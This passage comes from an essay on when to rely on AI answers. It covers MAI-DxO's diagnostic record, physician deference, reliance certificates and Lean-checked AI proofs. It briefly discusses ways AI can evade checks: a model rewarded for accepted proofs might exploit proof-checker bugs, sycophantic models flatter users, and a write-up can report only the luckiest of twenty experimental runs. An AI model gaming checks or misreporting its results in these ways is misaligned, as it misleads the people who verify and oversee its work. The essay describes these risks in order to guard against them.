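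By this standard, MAI-DxO's record is a good reason to expect it to succeed on similar cases. Luck is unlikely to explain much of that record. If the system's true success rate on the journal cases were 83%, its score on 304 of them would usually fall between about 79% and 87%. The same argument would apply if MAI-DxO were a conscious doctor or a very large table of symptoms.

A track record also covers a less obvious condition for relying on an answer, which is that the system gives the answer it worked out. The judge scores the diagnosis that MAI-DxO displays, so if the system sometimes reached the right diagnosis and then gave another, those cases would already count as errors.

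AlphaFold 2's record of protein predictions is easier to use. It became known through a contest to predict protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, so it could not have learned the answers in advance. It also gives a confidence score for each part of a shape, which shows biologists where to be careful, whereas an overall figure of 80% doesn't show a patient which diagnoses to doubt.

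### Different patients and different models

Relying on a track record assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones, but MAI-DxO's earlier cases were simulated. It got its information from the gatekeeper, which answers in clear clinical language, while real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes lie. Nori, Daswani and colleagues explain in *SDBench*, their guide to the benchmark, that the gatekeeper also had to make up a realistic result when the system ordered a test that was missing from the case record.

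The gatekeeper had access to the right diagnosis while making up these results, so it could have revealed it. For the 2025 version, physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, some real and some invented. They flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had revealed the diagnosis. The gatekeeper therefore probably didn't help MAI-DxO with hints, but the review doesn't show how MAI-DxO would cope with a confused patient. Microsoft plans to test this at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and physicians will assess them independently.

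A system's track record also depends on which patients it was tested on. None of the patients in the journal cases was healthy, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease in healthy people. The emergency cases come from records of people admitted to hospital, so they probably leave out most people a doctor would have sent home.

Suppose a system detects a disease in 80% of the people who have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease, it makes 400 correct reports of disease and 50 false ones, so 89% of these reports are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 have the disease, it makes 40 correct reports and 95 false ones, so only 30% are right. A patient in the second group therefore has much less reason to believe a report of disease, even though the system's error rates are the same in both groups.

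Models also change, so a track record applies only to the version that was tested. MYCIN behaved the same way until somebody edited its rules, whereas the GPT-4o update made ChatGPT more flattering within a day. A hospital study may take years, and by then the company will probably have replaced the model.

An advantage of simulated cases is that researchers can rerun them for each new version. In 2025, computing for the model itself cost about 15 cents per case, or $46 for all 304. But a newer model may have been trained on the published cases. To guard against this, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 most recent cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the others. Researchers will need newer cases for each new model, and the journal publishes only a few dozen a year.

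### When the physician and the machine disagree

Suppose a physician and MAI-DxO give different diagnoses for an emergency patient. Round their success rates to 47% and 80%, and assume that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. Then the probabilities are

only the machine is right: 0.80 × 0.53 = 42.4%;

only the physician is right: 0.20 × 0.47 = 9.4%.

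Exactly one of them is right in 51.8% of cases, and in 42.4/51.8 = 82% of those it is the machine.

That figure slightly overstates how often the machine is right, because the machine and the physician can disagree and both be wrong. Both are wrong in 0.20 × 0.53 = 10.6% of cases. If they never made the same wrong diagnosis, the machine would be right in 42.4/62.4 = 68% of their disagreements, the physician in 15%, and neither in 17%.

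Their errors are probably not independent, since a rare disease with misleading symptoms can fool both. If both are wrong in a share *b* of cases, only the machine is right in 0.53 − *b* and only the physician is right in 0.20 − *b*. When exactly one is right, the chance that it is the machine is therefore

(0.53 − *b*)/(0.73 − 2*b*).

| Both wrong | Only the machine right | Only the physician right | Machine's share when one is right | At least one right |
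|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 20% | 73% | 100% |
| 10.6% (independent) | 42.4% | 9.4% | 82% | 89.4% |
| 15% | 38% | 5% | 88% | 85% |
| 20% | 33% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

Shared errors strengthen the case for siding with the machine when it and the physician disagree, because the more often the physician is wrong when the machine is, the fewer cases there are in which only the physician is right. But shared errors also make a second opinion less useful. In the last row, the physician never catches a mistake by the machine, and their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct because they may have made the same error.

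Private information has the opposite effect. In the simulation, physicians and the machine could get the same facts by asking the same gatekeeper. On a ward, a physician may notice that a patient smells of alcohol, or hear from a relative about a recent trip abroad. Suppose that, in cases where the physician has such a clue and the machine lacks it, the physician is right 80% of the time and the machine 50%. If exactly one is right, the chance that it is the machine is now

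(0.50 × 0.20)/(0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.80) = 20%.

These figures are invented, but the effect is general. A physician with such a clue should give it to the machine and ask for a new diagnosis. If that diagnosis still differs from the physician's, the physician no longer has this reason to overrule the machine.

The 47% is also an average over physicians and cases. If a physician is right 70% of the time, the machine would be the correct one in only 63% of the cases where exactly one of them is right. Physicians may also be more accurate than usual when they feel certain, but they may feel certain because the case is easy, and then the machine is probably more accurate too.

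### Whether to defer

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that laypeople should let an authority's word replace their own reasons for a belief, rather than add it to them. The calculation gives some support to this view. A physician who always accepted the machine's diagnosis would be right 80% of the time. One who overruled it in a random quarter of disagreements would be right about 72% of the time, losing a quarter of the 42.4% of cases in which only the machine is right and gaining a quarter of the 9.4% in which only the physician is.

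Jennifer Lackey objects that people who have set their own reasons aside can't notice when an authority says something outrageous. She would treat experts as advisers and weigh their word with the other evidence. The table also supports her. If their errors are independent, a physician who overruled the machine only when it was wrong and the physician was right would be right 89.4% of the time. No physician could do that every time, but one who catches a few absurd diagnoses and otherwise defers would do better than 80%.

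So the dispute depends partly on whether the physician can tell good reasons for overruling the machine from bad ones. A clue the machine never received is usually a good reason. A vague feeling that the diagnosis is wrong may also be one, but the study did not test whether physicians are more likely to doubt MAI-DxO when it is wrong. A hospital could measure this by recording each disagreement and later checking who was right.

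Rico Hauswald has examined whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority, an authority on what to believe. On the usual account, such an authority intends to pass its beliefs on to laypeople by telling them. A system without beliefs or intentions seems unable to do this, so either the account must be broadened or the system is not an epistemic authority. The calculation can be done without settling this question, because it uses only success rates and how they are related.

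### Instrument or testifier

Philosophers have compared AI systems with thermometers and witnesses. A thermometer is an instrument, and its reading is evidence because its makers understand how it responds to heat and have tested it. A witness gives testimony, which means telling people something and, on most accounts, vouching for it.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that an informant deserves trust, rather than mere reliance, only if it presents what it believes to be true. He borrows an example from Lackey about a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it well because her job requires it. Pupils who learned what she really thought might feel betrayed. Pritchard thinks generative AI can't meet this condition because it doesn't understand its own words, and that in this respect it is more like a thermometer than a liar.

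Philosophers dispute whether language models understand or believe anything, but Pritchard's example also shows why relying on them doesn't depend on whether they do. He accepts that the pupils "can and should rely" on what the teacher tells them. Her lessons are accurate because she follows a sound syllabus, whatever she herself believes.

Several philosophers place chatbots between instruments and witnesses. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller use the term "quasi-testimony" for outputs that function as testimony although no person is testifying. They stress that machines make different kinds of mistakes from people, since a tiny input error can produce a large output error. Fintan Mallory compares talking to a chatbot to a game of make-believe. He thinks the chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, but that we can treat them as if someone had said them and still learn about the world, much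 as we learn from scientific instruments.

Eamon Duede argues that scientists have different justifications for relying on instruments and on experts, and that neither applies to deep learning, the method behind both language models and AlphaFold. Nobody can explain MAI-DxO's diagnoses, for example, the way an engineer can explain a thermometer's readings, and it has no medical licence that could be revoked. Its simulated panel of doctors writes out a debate that reads like one between experts, but the explanations a model gives may not reflect what determined its answer.

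MYCIN is easier to classify. People wrote its rules and could trace every conclusion back to them, so it was an instrument for applying specialists' knowledge.

Of these positions, only the one that treats the machine as a full testifier requires it to have a mind, and only if testimony requires belief or intention. Under the others, people can learn from a machine that has neither. How people classify the machine still affects what they should check. They should check whether an instrument works under present conditions, and with a witness they should also consider motives. Both checks apply to a flattering chatbot, even if "motive" is only shorthand for what its training rewarded.

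### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard's second argument also applies to instruments. He grants that generative AI is reliable, meaning that it is very probably right, but denies that it is safe. He calls a result safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. Someone hanging from a penthouse balcony may survive, but their survival is not safe in this sense because they could easily have fallen.

One of his examples is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. It is reliable by his definition, yet nobody should trust it. In another, you conclude that your lottery ticket has lost just because the odds are so long. You are almost certainly right, but you don't know that it has lost, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. You would know if you had read the result in a respected newspaper, because newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

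Pritchard believes that hallucinations put generative AI in the same class as the lottery guess. A model can invent a source in the middle of an accurate answer, and an imperceptible change to a picture can mislead it. He attributes this to indifference to truth, and points out that a model usually withdraws a false claim as soon as the user challenges it. If he is right, people can't gain knowledge from generative AI simply by trusting it, but they can if they check its answer independently, for example by ordering another test.

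How models behave when challenged is weak evidence for indifference. Sycophantic models also withdraw correct answers, so giving in shows how they respond to users rather than how they produced the first answer. The risk of error varies by question. A model that correctly names the capital of France however people phrase the question could not easily have been wrong about it. Safety, like reliability, seems to apply to classes of questions rather than to generative AI as a whole.

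A reliabilist can go further and ask what safety adds once we know the success rate. A parachute that fails once in 100 jumps is alarming even if we ignore the jumps that nearly failed, because someone who makes 100 jumps has a 63% chance of at least one failure. Pritchard says that jumpers carry a reserve to make the outcome safe, but the reserve also makes it more reliable. If each parachute fails independently 1% of the time, both will fail on one jump in 10,000.

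The lottery is a better example, because knowledge still seems to be missing even though the odds of error are tiny. But it is about what someone knows, whereas a patient has to decide what to do. A ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning $10 million is worth about a dollar and costs nothing to keep, so its owner would be foolish to tear it up, whether or not they know it has lost. The same reasoning applies to a patient who must choose between two diagnoses and can get no further tests. Physicians who are right 47% of the time could easily be wrong too, so the patient should usually prefer the source with the better record, even if neither provides knowledge.

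Safety does add something when conditions change. Pritchard's parachute nearly fails every time it opens. Another parachute opens easily except when it has a rare hidden defect. If both fail 1% of the time, they are equally dangerous on an ordinary jump. But in damp weather or with a heavier jumper, Pritchard's may fail far more often. Similarly, if MAI-DxO's right diagnoses depended on small details of how the gatekeeper worded its answers, the 80% would be a poor guide to its performance with real patients. A hospital has reason to look for this kind of fragility before it has any record of its own.

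### Testing a single recommendation

Checking for fragility is possible even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (September 2026), Shai Vardi and João Sedoc propose a "reliance certificate" that grades a recommendation by how far the circumstances can change before the model recommends something else. They build partly on the same idea of safety that Pritchard uses.

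Suppose a physician asks a model whether to give an adult with meningitis drug A or drug B, and it recommends A. Another model then writes four tiers of variations on the question, and the first model answers each variation several times.

| Tier | What changes | Example | Grade if the recommendation first changes here |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | Ask the same question again | No warrant |
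| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | Name drug B first | No warrant |
| T2 | The case becomes more specific | The patient has kidney disease | Conditional warrant |
| T3 | The case becomes broader or different but related | The patient is a child | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that passes all four tiers receives the grade "strong warrant". A lower grade can still be useful. For example, if the model switches to drug B for patients with kidney disease, the switch may be excellent medicine, and the physician now knows to check the patient's kidneys before following the advice.

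Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificate on choices between two options, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's Llama family. Independent raters agreed with the intended tier for 23 of 24 sampled variations. With the help of experts, the researchers had sorted 40 questions in advance by how much support the recommendations deserved. Recommendations that deserved more support tended to receive higher grades, with a clear trend for five of six models. On another 100 questions, people agreed with one another more about the choices that received higher grades. This held for all seven models tested, although for one it could have been chance. The grades also carried information that the models' own statements of confidence did not.

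None of these comparisons checks an answer against the correct one, because the method is for questions whose correct answers are unavailable. People can agree on a wrong answer, and a model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on easy questions would often pass the first tier, because it usually gets those questions wrong again when asked again. A program that ignored the patient and always recommended drug A would pass all four tiers and earn the highest grade.

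The certificate is therefore better at exposing bad recommendations than at confirming good ones. If the model's recommendation changes when the physician names the drugs in a different order, the physician has a strong reason not to rely on the model, whatever its average score. If the recommendation never changes, the physician still needs evidence from patients with confirmed diagnoses that the model is right about cases like this one.

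## Machine-checked proofs: relying on an answer without relying on its author

A proof sets out the steps from its assumptions to its conclusion, so anyone who can follow the steps can check them, whereas a patient can't tell whether a diagnosis is right just by reading it. Computers can now check proofs too, so mathematicians can accept a theorem from an AI system that has no track record.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The Unique Games proof is one of these.

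### What OpenAI proved

The conjecture is about satisfying many constraints at once. For example, every house in a town might need one of twelve colours, with a rule for each pair of neighbouring houses that matches every colour of one house with exactly one colour of the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find. Once you choose a colour for one house, the rules determine its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours' colours, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, you can start again with another colour for the first house, and there are only twelve to try.

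Suppose even the best colouring breaks 1% of the rules. You don't know which ones, and following a single bad rule can spoil the colour of every house after it. The conjecture implies that, with enough colours, it is extremely hard even to distinguish a town where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the problem remains difficult even if you would accept a poor approximation. The technical term is "NP-hard", which means a fast method for this problem would also give fast methods for thousands of others that most computer scientists believe have none.

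The result settles how well computers can approximate many other problems. For example, suppose you want to split a group of people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite teams. A standard method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible split. The Unique Games theorem implies that guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called the day of the release one of the biggest in mathematical history. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper almost unreadable. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and she had to ask another OpenAI model to work out what one central component was supposed to do. The proof relies on a new construction that she called "alien craziness", and she still thinks there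 may be a more natural one.

Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far, but he was "pretty sure" this one was correct and pointed to the Lean version. In the experiments on chatbots, fluent writing made false answers more believable. Here, specialists accepted a badly written answer because they had a better way to judge it than the quality of its writing.

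### How a proof checker works

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. You may need a long search to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051. But if someone offers you 83 and 97, you can check them with a single multiplication, whether they came from a mathematician or a lucky guess.

A proof checker does something similar for theorems. Here is a small theorem in Lean, adapted from an example in *Lean (proof assistant)*:

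```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states that for any two claims *p* and *q*, "*p* and *q*" implies "*q* and *p*". The rest is the proof. The second line assumes "*p* and *q*" and calls this assumption *h*. The third splits the goal into two parts, proving *q* and proving *p*. The fourth proves *q* by taking the right half of *h*, and the last proves *p* by taking the left half.

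Lean turns these instructions into a more basic object and passes it to a small program called the kernel. The kernel treats a proof of "*p* and *q*" as a pair containing a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. The finished proof is a procedure that takes such a pair and returns its parts in reverse order. The kernel checks that the first part returned is a proof of *q* and the second a proof of *p*. If you swapped the last two lines, the procedure would return a proof of *p* where the statement requires a proof of *q*, and Lean would reject it.

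You could also replace the four lines of proof with the single word "grind", which tells Lean to search for a proof. The search is complicated and may contain mistakes, but this doesn't matter much, because the kernel checks whatever it finds. An AI model can take the place of "grind", since the kernel checks its proofs too. You can know that a step follows without understanding how the model came up with it.

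Longer proofs also need definitions of terms such as "prime number" or "network". Most of these definitions come from a shared library. More than 750 people had contributed over 270,000 theorems to it by June 2026, according to a presentation from Lean (2026).

### Whether the theorem says what people think it says

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't check that the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's guide to reading such proofs, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

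*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ.

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and somebody will eventually notice. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone tried to fix the example by requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0, but typed "less than" by accident. No natural number is less than 0, so the statement would be true because it applied to no numbers. Lean would accept a very short proof, and anyone who didn't read the statement might think it had confirmed Fermat's Last Theorem.

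A formal statement can also be correct but cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered more, but readers may see the word "Lean" and assume it did.

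A reader can check the statement of a theorem like "swap" in seconds, but the definitions for some other theorems take up thousands of lines. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions, many written by AI, determine what the theorem's statement means. The Xena post says that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and that the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

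That is reasonable up to a point, although it sounds circular. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list. If the code defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, so a proof is evidence that this hasn't happened. But a proof doesn't protect against a definition that is too broad, because if one entry on the list accidentally covered every group, the theorem would be trivial to prove.

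### Trusting the checker

Somebody also has to run the check. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. One person who tried to check it ran out of memory, then succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores that Anthropic provided. Most people who accept the result will therefore rely on someone else's report that the check succeeded. They still don't have to rely on the model, and anybody with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

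The kernel itself could be wrong. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that Lean's designers kept the kernel small partly because errors in a similar program, Coq, had occasionally let false theorems through. Nobody reported such an error in the kernel of Lean 3, an earlier version.

The current version of Lean did have a bug that would have allowed a proof of any statement. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited this bug, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number, and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account that they received a report three days after the "disproof" was published and issued a fix within an hour.

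People can protect themselves by running a second checker written by different programmers. One such checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But according to the release notes from Lean (2026), Kumar built a proof that exploited both the Lean bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The nanoda bug has also been fixed. Fooling two checkers is presumably harder than fooling one, but their agreement is weaker evidence when someone designs a proof to fool both.

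For this reason, the manual for Lean distinguishes between honest mistakes and deliberate deception. The ordinary check catches unfinished proofs and accidental errors, but assumes that any imported code was written honestly. For riskier cases, including "unaligned AI", the manual recommends a stricter procedure. Someone first writes the theorem's statement on a trusted computer, and a separate program then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. This prevents whoever submits the proof from quietly changing the statement. However, the July bug worked under the stricter procedure too.

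### How a check replaces the author's reputation

A good check can make even an unreliable author useful. Suppose a share *s* of an author's proofs are correct, and a check passes all the correct ones and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

| Correct before the check | Correct after a check that passes 20% of wrong proofs | Correct after a check that passes 0.1% of wrong proofs |
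|---|---|---|
| 9% | 33% | 99% |
| 50% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 98% | 99.99% |

The author's record still matters a great deal with the weaker check, but hardly at all with the stronger one. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, which is roughly 9 groups for every 100 problems. Even if the model had produced a wrong proof for each of the remaining problems, a mathematician with a good checker could have discarded those proofs and kept the rest.

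The model's intelligence explains how it found a proof that specialists had failed to find for more than twenty years, but the reason to believe the theorem is that the proof passed a machine check. We would have equally good reason to believe it if a mindless program had produced the same Lean code by luck. In terms of the four conditions for reliance, the check shows that the answer is right and gives the user a way to know it, so the author's competence no longer matters. It also doesn't matter whether the model reported what it had really worked out, because the check applies to the proof it displays.

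This is also true of human authors. Peter Scholze, one of the most admired mathematicians alive, spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of one of his theorems and was left with "small lingering" doubts. His reputation was an excellent reason for other people to believe the theorem, but it wasn't enough for him, and in 2020 he challenged others to formalise the proof in Lean.

An author's confident tone also has no effect on a proof checker. When mathematicians tried OpenAI's much older model o4-mini, Yang Hui He joked to Scientific American that it had mastered "proof by intimidation", because it stated everything with so much authority that people might be afraid to object.

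The table leaves out the possibility that *f* may depend on the author. An unskilled author who makes random mistakes is very unlikely to trigger a bug in the kernel. But a highly skilled one rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted might find such a bug, much as a perceptive flatterer finds out what a user wants to hear, so greater intelligence is a reason to use a stricter check.

### Results without a formal check

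OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The three were among about 400 manuscripts without a Lean version, so the known failures are under 1% of that group. Most of the rest may well be right, but a reader can't tell which ones. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues".

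Without a formal check, experts have to read the proofs. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians ran First Proof, a challenge in which AI systems attempted ten research problems the group had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at all ten and notes that it is hard to tell whether they are correct without expert review. After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought that at least five were probably correct. It had also expected its attempt at the second problem to be correct, but concluded from the organisers' comments and other mathematicians' analysis that it was wrong.

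Experimental research is harder to check than mathematics. Suppose you ask a model to invent a better way of training AI systems. It tries twenty methods, none of which helps, and writes up the one that scored best. Every number in the write-up may be accurate, but the improvement is only luck. You couldn't tell this from the write-up alone, but you could find out by running the winning method several more times, which might be expensive, or by reading the records of the other nineteen attempts.

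We also have a general reason not to assume that a model that is good at proofs will be as dependable in research of this kind. Formal checking lets developers reward a model for correct proofs automatically, even millions of times, and lets everyone else recognise its successes. We should therefore expect models to be most impressive in fields where their answers are easy to check. Their successes there are weaker evidence of how well they will do in fields where good answers are hard to tell from bad ones.

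### Checking software

One objection is that most people don't ask chatbots to prove theorems, and that formal checking takes too much work for almost anything else. Until recently, this seemed true of software. Programmers can state precisely what a program should do and prove that it does, but proving the seL4 operating system kernel correct took 20 person-years.

AI has made machine-checked proofs much easier to produce. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used file compression program, into Lean and then proved it correct. The main theorem, which *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reproduces, is that compressing any file below a size limit and then decompressing it gives back exactly the original file. Ordinary testing can't establish this because there are too many possible files to try.

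The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller, since a pair of programs that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The AI's version also passed zlib's existing tests, which is some evidence that it does its job, but the theorem's omission of file size shows why people need to read what a program's proof establishes. Researchers later ran the software 105 million times on automatically generated inputs. They found no memory errors that an attacker could exploit, but they found a bug in the part of Lean that runs programs. They also found a way to make the software stop responding, in a component that nobody had verified.

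The presentation from Lean lists Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft among Lean's industrial users. But a useful proof about a program can still cover very little of what people want from the program. For example, a photo viewer proven never to crash with a memory error might still show every photograph upside down.

### Questions that proof can't settle

The objection about cost is therefore getting weaker, at least for software. A much stronger objection is that most questions can't be formally checked. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but most questions people ask, such as when Adam Kalai was born, depend on assumptions about the world that no proof can establish. Programmers could have proved that MYCIN applied its rules exactly as written, but the proof would not have shown that the rules were good medicine.

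For other questions, people can't say precisely enough what would count as a right answer. Someone who asks whether to leave a job, or whether an apology sounds sincere, has no formal statement to give to a checker. Even when a question is precise, its answer can be hard to check. If a system proposes a route through fifty cities, you can add up the distances in a minute, but confirming that no shorter route exists may take far more work.

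Many answers combine parts that a program can check with parts that it can't, and separating them reduces how much a user has to take on trust. If a model recommends 10 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight and works out that a 70-kilogram patient needs 700 milligrams, a calculator can confirm the multiplication. To judge whether 10 milligrams per kilogram is the right dose, the physician needs clinical evidence of how patients have responded to the drug, or a source with a good record.
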